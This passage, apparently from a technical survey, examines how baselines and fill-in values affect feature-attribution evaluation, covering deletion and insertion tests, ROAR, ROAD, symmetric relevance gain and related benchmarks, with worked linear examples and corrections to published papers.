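### Comparing baselines in geoscience and EEG

Higgs and colleagues knew the equations of the system their network forecasts, which few users do. They put the derivatives from these equations into the formula for integrated gradients, with the average state as the baseline, and obtained a reference that doesn't depend on the network. They compared the explanations at 500 states of the three-variable system.

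Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values, both starting from the average state, agreed well with this reference. For nearly all the methods tested, the correlation between the sizes of attributions and those of the matching reference was between 0.86 and 0.99. It fell to between 0.19 and 0.33 when methods with a user-chosen baseline were judged against the reference for gradient times input, or the reverse. Gradient times input uses a different starting state and only one gradient, and either difference could have caused the drop.

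The network's attributions departed most from the physics in the stable regions, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well without having learned the right relationships. A good baseline can't correct this, because integrated gradients explains how the network makes its forecasts, not how the weather works. Higgs and colleagues list reasonable starting states for a forecasting model, including the usual weather for the day, a reference forecast and another forecast from the same set. They warn that the straight line between two realistic states may pass through physically meaningless ones.

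Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, report a case where the baseline seemed to matter little. They trained a network to detect depression from recordings of the brain's electrical activity, taken with 19 electrodes from 140 people, half of them patients. When they computed integrated gradients with 100 steps and two kinds of baseline, the ranking of the electrodes stayed reasonably stable.

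This is weaker evidence than it looks. They standardised each electrode's signal, so their zero baseline was the average signal, although they describe it as a complete absence of signal. Their methods section describes the other baseline as Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data, but their results section refers to baselines specific to each person. If they used the noise, both baselines were centred on the average signal. They also averaged the absolute attributions over time and over each person's segments before ranking the electrodes, which can hide large differences within a single recording.

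In Šarčević and Frid's comparison of methods, Deep SHAP ranked the electrodes quite differently from the others, with rank correlations between 0.36 and 0.44, whereas integrated gradients and two other methods had correlations of 0.87 or higher with one another. They attribute the difference to the assumptions behind each method. But the baseline may explain part of it, because Deep SHAP used 40 randomly chosen training segments as its background sample and integrated gradients did not. Running integrated gradients from the same 40 segments and averaging the results would have separated the two explanations.

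## Deletion and insertion tests: choosing the fill-in value

Deletion and insertion tests are the usual way to decide which ranking is better when two baselines rank the same features differently, because they need only the model and the input. Petsiuk and colleagues designed them to avoid relying on human expectations. If a classifier recognises a car by the road beneath it, an explanation that highlights the road is correct, even though it would score poorly against a person's outline of the car. But the tester has to replace the removed features with something, and so must choose a baseline again.

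### The procedure

A deletion test on one input has five steps:

1. Sort the features by attribution, highest first.
2. Divide the sorted list into groups, for example 224 pixels each.
3. Replace the first group with the fill-in value, run the model and record its output.
4. Replace the next group as well, record the output again, and continue until no original feature is left.
5. Plot the outputs against the share of features replaced and take the area under the curve, which is roughly the average of the recorded outputs.

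Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "goldfish" and the tester deletes the pixels in four groups. With the first explanation, the outputs are 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, which average 0.125. With the second, they are 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which average 0.45. The first explanation scores better because its top pixels had more effect on the model's output. The tester then averages the areas over many photographs.

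In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed an early version of the deletion test for colour images, in which they replaced small blocks of pixels with random noise. Many researchers still call the procedure pixel flipping.

A tester can also remove the least influential features first. If the explanation is good, the output then stays high until many features have been removed, so a larger area under the curve is better. The insertion test is this same test run backwards, provided that both use the same fill-in. Inserting the top 10% of pixels gives the same picture as removing the bottom 90%.

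Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) prove in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that the insertion and deletion areas are equivalent when both tests use the same fill-in. But their deletion formula removes the least important features first. Petsiuk and colleagues remove the most important first, which produces different intermediate images and can lead to a different conclusion.

Petsiuk and colleagues also use a different fill-in for each test. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, because the classifier can mistake an oval patch of pixels on a plain background for a balloon. Deletion uses a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. Both reasons are sensible, but the two tests then compare the photograph with different baselines. Møller and colleagues still follow this practice and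 report the insertion area minus the deletion area.

### A random ordering as the control

The control is a random ordering of the same features. Without one, a tester can't tell whether the output fell because the explanation ranked the right features first or because any change to the input would lower it. For the product $f=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with a fill-in of 0, removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so every ordering, including a random one, gets the lowest possible deletion score.

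In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) work out what score to expect from a random ordering of the features. Their version of the test, for models that predict a quantity, replaces the values in one row of data with those from another, one feature at a time. It measures the area between the resulting curve and a straight line joining the outputs on the two rows. If the model is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, a random ordering scores zero on average. Joint effects of several features move this average away from zero. In one of their experiments, a random ordering scored 4.2 on the insertion test and −4.3 on the deletion test. Hama and colleagues prove that the expected scores on the two tests always sum to zero, so they suggest adding the two scores.

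A random ordering can even lower the class score faster than an explanation's ranking does. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, tested Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of a photograph, on an ImageNet classifier. Early in the test, masking random pixels lowered the score faster than masking Grad-CAM's top pixels. The classifier seems to be more sensitive to the isolated dots that random masking produces than to the solid patch that Grad-CAM's pixels form. When Wang and Wang masked random pixels within the region Grad-CAM ranked highest, the score fell faster than with either method alone, so both the location and the scatter of the pixels matter. A fair control should therefore remove groups of pixels of the same size and shape as the explanation does.

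### Settings a tester must fix

| Setting | Common options | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| fill-in value | constant, noise, blur, inpainting | decides what counts as removal; black does nothing to the black background of an MNIST digit |
| size and shape of groups | single pixels, squares, segments that follow outlines | tiny groups cost many model runs and can disturb the model by their scatter; large ones give a coarse curve |
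| order | most or least influential first | the two orders can favour different methods |
| sign of attributions | signed or absolute values | decides whether evidence against the class counts as influential |
| stopping point | all features, or only the first part | late steps use heavily altered inputs |
| output to track | class probability, raw class score, accuracy, change of predicted class | can change the winner, or even which direction is good |
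| summary | area, or correlation between attributions and output changes | area uses only the order of the features; correlation also uses the sizes of the attributions |

The output to track should be chosen with care. Wang and Wang point out that an attribution explains the score of one class, whereas accuracy depends on the scores of all classes. If a pixel supports "cat" and "dog" equally, removing it lowers the score for "cat" without changing the decision. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports separate tests for the class score and for accuracy. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tracks how often the predicted class changes, so a large area under the deletion curve becomes good instead of bad.

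Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much several settings change the area under the curve for a random ordering of image segments. Changing the fill-in typically moved the area by 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.074 for the number of segments, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the segments.

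### The linear case

For a linear model, one can work out exactly which explanation a given fill-in favours. Let $f(x)=c+\sum_i w_ix_i$ with $d$ features, and let the tester replace each removed feature with a constant $b$. Replacing feature $i$ lowers the output by

$$g_i=w_i(x_i-b)$$

whichever other features have already gone. If the tester removes the features in the order $u_1,\dots,u_d$, the output after $k$ steps is $f(x)$ minus the first $k$ of these reductions. Adding up all $d$ outputs gives

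$$\text{Deletion}=d\,f(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{d}(d-j+1)\,g_{u_j}$$

The first reduction has the multiplier $d$ because it lowers every output that the tester records. The last has the multiplier 1.

Suppose a feature with reduction $g$ comes just before one with a larger reduction $h$. Swapping them raises the multiplier of $h$ by one and lowers that of $g$ by one, so the score falls by $h-g$. Repeating such swaps lowers the score until the features are in descending order of $w_i(x_i-b)$, so this order is best.

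Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley with baseline $b$ also give feature $i$ of a linear model the attribution $w_i(x_i-b)$. An explanation that uses the fill-in value as its baseline therefore always gets the best possible score, and one with another baseline can tie only if it orders the features equally well. The proof also works if each feature has its own constant.

For example, with the courier's tariff $f=2x_1+x_2$ at one kilometre ($x_1=1$) and three parcels ($x_2=3$), integrated gradients ranks parcels first if the baseline is $(0,0)$ and distance first if it is $(0,2)$.

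| Fill-in | Outputs, parcels removed first | Score | Outputs, distance removed first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2, 0 | **2** | 3, 0 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 4, 2 | 6 | 3, 2 | **5** |

Each explanation scores better than the other when the deletion test uses its own baseline as the fill-in value. Both correctly answer different questions, and the deletion test can't determine which question is better.

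Hama and colleagues extend the result to any model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, whether or not those effects are linear. It also holds for an increasing function of such a sum, as in logistic regression. The sorted order makes the sum as small as possible after every step, so an increasing function of the sum is also as small as possible.

The result fails when features interact. In an example by Hama and colleagues, three features raise the output by 3, 2 and 1 when each is added alone, but the first two overlap. If the overlap reduces their combined gain by 1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the features in that order gives outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which sum to 11. Inserting the third feature before the second gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which sum to 11.5, so ranking features by their correct Shapley values doesn't give the highest sum. Hama and colleagues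 don't regard this as an error in either measure, because a Shapley value averages a feature's gain over all orders while the test uses only one.

Even so, the linear result predicts much of how real networks behave. Hama and colleagues trained a network on electron collisions recorded at CERN to predict the combined mass of two electrons from 16 features. They ran the insertion test, where higher scores are better, on 2,000 collisions with different reference rows.

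| Method | Reference: a similar real collision | Reference: the average of all collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 18.5 | 23.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.3 | 21.5 |
| LIME | 17.3 | 11.9 |
| Gradient times input | 7.6 | 21.6 |
| Random ordering | −0.4 | 4.2 |

Gradient times input went from a distant fourth in this table to second in the second test. That test used the average collision as its reference row, which was all zeros because Hama and colleagues had standardised the features. Zero also happens to be the implicit baseline of gradient times input. Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did well in both tests, but their baseline in each test was that test's reference row.

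### Two propositions about fill-in values

Picard and colleagues use linear models to argue that the choice of fill-in decides which attribution method is best. Their first proposition is that four methods are optimal when the fill-in is zero: gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion (which blanks one feature at a time) and RISE (which averages the model's outputs over random masks). This is the $b=0$ case of the result above, and it assumes that the methods themselves also use zero. The printed proof drops a minus sign, but the conclusion is right.

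The second proposition is wrong as printed. Picard and colleagues conclude that when the tester adds noise, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, to each removed feature, the best order sorts the features by weight alone, largest first. This order would favour saliency, which uses the plain gradient, and the version of SmoothGrad that averages plain gradients.

The noise has an average of one half, however, so adding it to feature $i$ raises the expected output by $w_i/2$. Removing the features with the smallest weights first therefore gives the lowest deletion score. Suppose the output is 10 and the weights are 2 and 1. Removing the feature with the larger weight first gives expected outputs of 11 and then 11.5, which sum to 22.5. Removing the other feature first gives 10.5 and then 11.5, which sum to 22.

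Whether the proposition holds depends on how one defines the noise:

| What the tester does to a removed feature | Expected fall in output | Best deletion order |
|---|---|---|
| adds noise with an average of ½ (as printed) | $-w_i/2$ | smallest weight first |
| adds noise with an average of 0 | 0 | all orders tie |
| adds noise with a negative average, $-m$ | $m\,w_i$ | largest weight first, as the proposition says |
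| replaces the value with noise whose average is ½ | $w_i(x_i-\tfrac12)$ | largest $w_i(x_i-\tfrac12)$ first |

In their experiments, Picard and colleagues describe the uniform fill-in as replacing the pixels, which corresponds to the last row. For a linear model, that test favours an explanation with a mid-grey baseline, not saliency. Their wider claim still holds despite this mistake, because the formula for a constant fill-in shows that the best attribution changes with $b$.

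### What happens on image classifiers

Picard and colleagues then ran the deletion test on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They compared over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 photographs and changed only the fill-in. They used 11 rules:

- three constant colours: zero, the mean colour of the data set and its median colour;
- the photograph's own mean colour, and a randomly chosen colour;
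- uniform noise and Gaussian noise;
- shuffled pixels, either across the whole photograph or within a small area;
- two kinds of scrambling in the frequency domain, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns.

The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the fill-in, so someone could choose a fill-in to make a particular method look good.

Picard and colleagues argue against using insertion instead of deletion, even though the insertion ranking was much more stable, because on average 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike those the model was trained on. They measured how far each altered image was from the training data by comparing the network's internal activations with those for the closest training image. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data, because the output is highest while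 the photograph is still mostly intact.

The insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill-in. Picard and colleagues think it favours whichever method gets the model back to familiar-looking images in the fewest steps. If so, the ranking could be stable without measuring faithfulness. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately from the rankings. On a vision transformer, where they used nine fill-ins and 6,000 explanations, insertion was less stable than before and deletion was as unstable as before.

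### Removing information while staying realistic

Picard and colleagues draw two criteria from these results. A fill-in should remove information about the object and keep the altered image close to the training data. They measure the first by how far the model's raw class scores fall as the fill-in spreads, and the second by the distance from the altered image to the closest training image.

The usual fill-ins that removed the most information also produced the least realistic images, while the ones that stayed realistic left the object recognisable. Inpainting doesn't solve this problem because it can restore the removed evidence. Picard and colleagues show one photograph with two masks, one random and one that follows the picture's structure. The inpainting model restored much the same content under both masks, so a random ordering and a sensible explanation would get similar deletion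 scores.

Their alternative is the zero-activation image, which serves as a model-specific baseline. They find it by solving

$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\big\|f_\ell\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $r$ is the average magnitude of each Fourier component across the data set, $\varphi$ holds the components' phases, $\mathcal F^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, and $f_\ell$ gives the activations entering the last layer. The search changes only $\varphi$, so the image keeps a photograph's usual mix of coarse and fine detail. The tester then fills removed regions with the matching parts of this image.

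The model-specific baseline offered a better trade-off than the other fill-ins, but this is weaker support than it seems because the method nearly optimises the two measures that Picard and colleagues used to judge it. Zero activations leave the last layer with only its bias terms, and they are no further from the training data than from the training image with the smallest activations. The result shows that the search works, although it may not find the best image. It doesn't show that the resulting deletion rankings are more faithful.

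### Combining both orders

Blücher and colleagues looked for a better way to score the test instead of a better fill-in. They used the test to rank six attribution methods and a random ordering on 100 ImageNet photographs, under 40 settings that combined five fill-ins, four numbers of segments and two versions of ResNet50. The fill-ins were the mean colour, pieces of training photographs, colours from the photograph itself, a simple inpainting algorithm and a diffusion model, which generates realistic images.

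Removing the most influential segments first produced 17 different rankings over the 40 settings, and removing the least influential first produced 23. In one example they compared integrated gradients, saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time:

| Fill-in | Order of removal | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training photographs | most influential first | integrated gradients | relevance propagation | saliency |
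| training photographs | least influential first | relevance propagation | saliency | integrated gradients |
| diffusion model | most influential first | relevance propagation | saliency | integrated gradients |
| diffusion model | least influential first | integrated gradients | relevance propagation | saliency |

They trace much of the disagreement to the random ordering. Let $A_{\text{random}}$ be the area under the curve when features are removed in random order. For a model that outputs probabilities, an explanation can beat the random ordering by at most $A_{\text{random}}$ when the most influential features go first, and by at most $1-A_{\text{random}}$ when the least influential go first. If a harsh fill-in ruins every prediction after only a few removals, $A_{\text{random}}$ might be 0.1. Methods can then beat the random ordering by at most 0.1 on the first test, so small chance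 differences can decide their ranking, while the second test leaves room for a difference of up to 0.9.

The symmetric relevance gain adds the two improvements, so that $A_{\text{random}}$ cancels:

$$\text{SRG}=(A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{most}})+(A_{\text{least}}-A_{\text{random}})=A_{\text{least}}-A_{\text{most}}$$

A random ordering scores zero on average and the theoretical maximum is 1, whatever the fill-in value. Equation 3 of the preprint labels $A_{\text{most}}$ "higher better" and $A_{\text{least}}$ "lower better", but these labels are swapped, as the preprint's diagram and later equations confirm.

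With the symmetric relevance gain, the 40 settings gave only 7 different rankings, which disagreed on neighbouring methods near the bottom. The scores also varied less across settings. For relevance propagation, the variance was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two one-sided gains. Blücher and colleagues acknowledge that Samek and colleagues had described a similar measure in an appendix, but that later researchers did not adopt it.

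Blücher and colleagues also treat $A_{\text{random}}$ as a sign of reliability, since the fill-in presumably doesn't disrupt a model that still recognises the object after random removals. By this standard the diffusion model was the most reliable. Picard and colleagues would read the same high curve as a failure to remove information. The curve alone can't show which reading is right, because it stays high both when the fill-in doesn't affect the model and when the fill-in restores the object. The curve also depends on how the network was trained. With the mean colour as the fill-in, one network quickly lost confidence, while another with the same architecture, whose training had included heavily altered images, kept predicting the right class.

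### Where the remedy falls short

The linear case shows that the symmetric relevance gain can't remove the influence of the fill-in completely. Reversing the order of removal reverses the multipliers, so the difference between the two summed scores is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}(d+1-2j)\,g_{u_j}$$

This is largest when the features are again in descending order of $w_i(x_i-b)$, which still depends on $b$. For the courier, ranking parcels first gives a gain of $3-2=1$ with the fill-in $(0,0)$ and $5-6=-1$ with $(0,2)$. The symmetric relevance gain removes the effect of a harsh or gentle fill-in on the scale of the scores, but explanations that use the fill-in as their baseline still have an advantage. Blücher and colleagues found that Shapley values scored best when they used the same fill-in as the test.

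Picard and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 fill-ins, 12 attribution methods and 14,000 explanations, and found the symmetric relevance gain as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the difference from the earlier study to its fill-ins, which removed relatively little information. The number of methods may also have contributed. Seven methods can be ranked in 5,040 orders and twelve in about 479 million, so with twelve there are many more close pairs that can swap places. Stability with a few very different methods is therefore weak evidence of stability in general.

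The same caution applies to a check by Møller and colleagues, who compared three methods on one image classifier with three fill-in values. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area. Ra-NEM is their own method, a network trained to predict attributions.

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

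The ranking never changed, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrank from 0.199 with zero fill-in to 0.063 with blur. Ra-NEM also had an advantage because its training rewarded it for doing well with these same three kinds of fill-in.

### Averaging ranks across settings

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show that a tester can easily make ordinary choices that change which explanation method wins. They applied three methods to an MNIST digit classifier and changed only the fill-in, from uniform noise to blur. Lower scores are better.

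| Method | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| Relevance propagation | 25.19 | **19.31** |

Switching between two common fill-ins moved relevance propagation from last to first, and neither choice would look suspicious in a paper. Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched for the settings that most favoured each method, trying three group sizes, three fill-ins (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blur) and attributions with or without rescaling. On a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. On ImageNet, saliency stayed ahead whichever method they tried to favour.

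Their remedy, the Mean Resilience Rank, averages each method's rank over all the settings. With $M$ methods, the lowest score in a setting gets rank 0 and the highest gets $M-1$, so a low average is good in a deletion test. They divide each rank by $M$ before averaging. Across the four data sets, relevance propagation averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41.

These differences are small. With three methods, the possible values run from 0 to 0.67, and methods of equal quality would average 0.33. The standard deviations were 0.14 for relevance propagation and about 0.3 for the other two. The average therefore gives some reason to doubt saliency but hardly separates relevance propagation from the third method.

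An ImageNet photograph has 50,176 pixels, so the three group sizes need 448, 224 and 112 steps. Testing each size with three fill-ins takes 2,352 model runs per photograph and method, compared with 224 for a single common setting. Rescaling shouldn't add runs, because multiplying all of a photograph's attributions by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

An average rank also hides how far apart the methods are, and it can change when somebody adds another method. The average also depends on which settings are included. Two of the three fill-ins that Wickstrøm and colleagues used were noise, which gave an advantage to methods that do well with noise. They admit that a badly chosen set of settings could make manipulation easier, and they recommend publishing the ranks for each data set alongside the average.

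## Tests that retrain the model or mask features inside it

A model's output may fall during a deletion test because the removed features mattered, or because the model has never seen a photograph with grey holes in it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect, known as distribution shift, can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The test accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on altered photographs, reached 63.53%, so lost information can't explain most of the original network's failure.

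Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument. They point out that, for one particular trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop. A model that had seen such inputs in training would be a different model. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model has learned from data, while its output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on things like its random initial weights. For example, suppose a developer trains a language model to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains its predictions by replacing the word with a special mask token. The model never saw a lone mask token during that training, so its output there, which every explanation uses as the reference, depends little on the data.

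### Missingness bias

Sometimes the fill-in value itself pushes the model's prediction toward a class, which is called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* shows a photograph of a flatworm with some 16-by-16-pixel patches blacked out. A ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. When half of each photograph in a large set was blacked out at random, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were blacked out first.

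This can make a deletion test useless. The same experiments ranked patches at random and with LIME explanations of three models: the ResNet-50, a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, and a vision transformer. Blacking out the top-ranked patches changed the first ResNet-50's predictions about equally fast under all four rankings. Other fill-in colours gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise fully blurred photographs, so it also removed less information.

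### Retraining on the altered data

Hooker and colleagues propose a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
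4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, and for each attribution method.

A larger fall in accuracy after retraining counts in the method's favour. The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered data sets. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than a random ordering. Two methods clearly did best. Both compute attributions for many noisy copies of an image, then one averages their squares and the other takes their variance.

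ROAR still needs a fill-in value, though the new model can learn to ignore it. A more serious problem is that the new model is not the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. If accuracy does not drop, the original model may still have used what was removed. This can happen with the model that uses one column and ignores an exact copy of it, because after the first column is removed, the new model can learn to use the copy.

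Suppose the model is $f=3x_1+x_3$, the column $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, and $x_3$ is independent of both. Every column has mean 0 and variance 1, and the target equals $f$ exactly. At the input $(1,1,1)$, marginal replacement gives the attributions $(3,0,1)$, which correctly describe the model. The tester then sets whole columns to their mean, one after another, and fits a new linear model each time. The table shows each new model's mean squared error, and a higher error is better for the explanation.

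| Order of removal | One column gone | Two gone | All gone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1,x_3,x_2$ (correct for the model) | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| $x_3,x_1,x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| $x_1,x_2,x_3$ (credits the unused copy) | 0 | 9 | 10 | 19 |

The correct order gets the worst score in the table, below the average of 14 for a random ordering. Removing $x_1$ does no damage because the retrained model uses $x_2$ instead. The best score goes to an order that ranks the unused copy above $x_3$, as conditional replacement would with its attributions of $(1.5,1.5,1)$. Hooker and colleagues recognize that accuracy may not drop until the last copy is removed, and they suggest testing the removal of several different shares of the features so that a sudden drop shows up. This would reveal the copies but wouldn't correct the scores.

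ROAR is better understood as a test of how well a method finds the informative features in a data set. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on generating baselines, describes it in roughly this way, and Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data supports this reading. They generated 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models stayed accurate until the informative features began to be removed. They concluded that the test without retraining gave a good score to a terrible ranking.

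But all 16 features contained the same random noise, and a linear model fitted to such data uses the uninformative features to cancel that noise. If $x_1$ is signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the noise alone, then $x_1-x_2$ recovers the signal, which requires both features. So the original model did rely on the 12 uninformative features, as the test without retraining indicated. ROAR's result was correct as a description of the data.

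### Information in the shape of the holes

Retraining also creates a new problem. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) illustrate it in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method ranks the object's pixels highest, so the tester removes them. The retrained model can then classify the picture by the position of the missing pixels, so its accuracy stays high and the good method gets a bad score.

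Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, measures how much knowing $A$ reveals about $B$. Rong and colleagues split what the altered image reveals about the class into three terms:

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The first term is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third offsets the second only if the mask is hard to infer from the altered image. A constant fill-in makes the holes obvious, so the third term is close to zero and the second counts in full.

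Masks can leak a great deal of information about an image's class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

Their remedy is a fill-in that hides the holes. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with the four direct neighbours counting twice as much as the diagonal ones:

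$$p=\frac16\sum_{\text{direct}}q+\frac1{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}}q$$

Here $p$ is the new value of the removed pixel and $q$ stands for the values of its neighbours.

If some of the neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect pixels that are exact averages.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods and compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With retraining and a constant fill-in, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings (−0.01). The new fill-in raised this correlation to 0.61. It also made rankings with and without retraining similar, raising their correlations for the two orders of removal from 0.15 and 0.09 to 0.84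 and 0.94. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining and call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". It took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with about 65 minutes for ROAR.

These figures show that ROAD gives consistent rankings, but not that the rankings are right. The fill-in also restores some of the removed information. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging the neighbours of an isolated pixel nearly recovers it, while the middle of a large hole stays lost. ROAD therefore probably favours attributions that form solid regions, and a retrained network could learn to fill in isolated pixels itself. Both effects would fit the persistent "blurriness bias" that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports in ROAR and ROAD.

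### Training one model on random removals

Training a single model on inputs with randomly chosen features missing, then testing every attribution method on that model, takes much less compute than retraining for each method. Random masks can't reveal the class, and the model learns to handle missing features.

Hase and colleagues do this for text. They add a second copy of each training example with only 5% to 50% of its words left in, chosen at random. Across six data sets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with random words removed. The training also changed the scores of explanations. On a data set of sentence pairs, they used a random search to find a few words that would keep the model confident in its prediction. The ordinary model was 1.5 points more confident on those few words than on the full text,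 while the model trained with the added copies was 15.4 points less confident. Hase and colleagues think the ordinary model made the search easier because unfamiliar inputs often push its confidence to an extreme. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies similar training to the language model RoBERTa and reports no loss of performance on any of 16 data sets.

In both cases the developer is supposed to use the model that has had this training, so the test and the explanation apply to the same model. This doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model already in use, since further training produces a different model.

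Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the model, meaning that they continue its training for a while, with up to a fraction $\beta$ of each input randomly masked. During the test they never remove more than that fraction. For an input of $n$ features, of which an explanation marks the top $s$ as important, they remove a random share of those $s$ features:

$$\alpha=\min\!\Big(\alpha_{\text{orig}},\;\frac{\beta n}{s}\Big)$$

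where $\alpha_{\text{orig}}$ is the share the tester would like to remove. For example, let an input have 1,000 features and $\beta$ be 0.1, so that the limit is 100 removals. If the explanation marks 400 features and the tester wants to remove half of them, the formula reduces the share to a quarter.

To check the test, Zheng and colleagues added more and more noise to one explanation, so they knew the right ranking in advance. The table gives the correlation between the right ranking and each test's ranking on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with the most important pixels removed first. Here −1 is a perfect result and 1 means the test ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order.

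| Test | SmoothGrad-squared explanations | Grad-CAM explanations |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary removal | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| random partial removal, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

ROAR did very badly on Grad-CAM, ranking the noisiest explanations highest. Partial removal alone fixed the first column, and fine-tuning made a clear difference only in the second. On a second image data set, partial removal scored a perfect −1.00 for both kinds of explanation without fine-tuning. But telling an explanation from a noisier copy of itself is easier than comparing two different methods. The number of removed pixels stays within what the model saw in training, but their arrangement may not, because an explanation's top pixels, unlike random ones, tend to cluster on the object.

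### Deleting a single patch

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) avoids this mismatch by deleting only one patch at a time and first fine-tuning the model on images, half of which have one random patch deleted. The model is therefore tested on the same kind of deletion it saw in training. The test, called the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), divides each image into 16 patches, deletes each patch in turn, and records how far the raw score of the correct class falls. It then computes the rank correlation between these falls and the summed attributions in each patch, and averages this correlation over all test images.

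The fine-tuning takes about seven hours for a ResNet-50. It raised accuracy on intact images from 76.12% to 76.92%. The fine-tuned network's confidence in the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, while a network of another design differed from the original by 0.133. The fine-tuned network therefore seems a reasonable stand-in for the original.

Hesse and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning and the test with different fill-ins. The ranking of methods with a zero fill-in correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for random values and at 0.96 with the ranking for a heavily blurred image. These rankings are much more stable than those from the ordinary deletion test, but the three fill-ins are more alike than they sound. Zero is the mean colour after preprocessing, and the random values, which ran from −1 to 1, also average zero. For a linear model, the expected falls would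 be identical for zero and random values. A black or white fill-in would have been a harder test.

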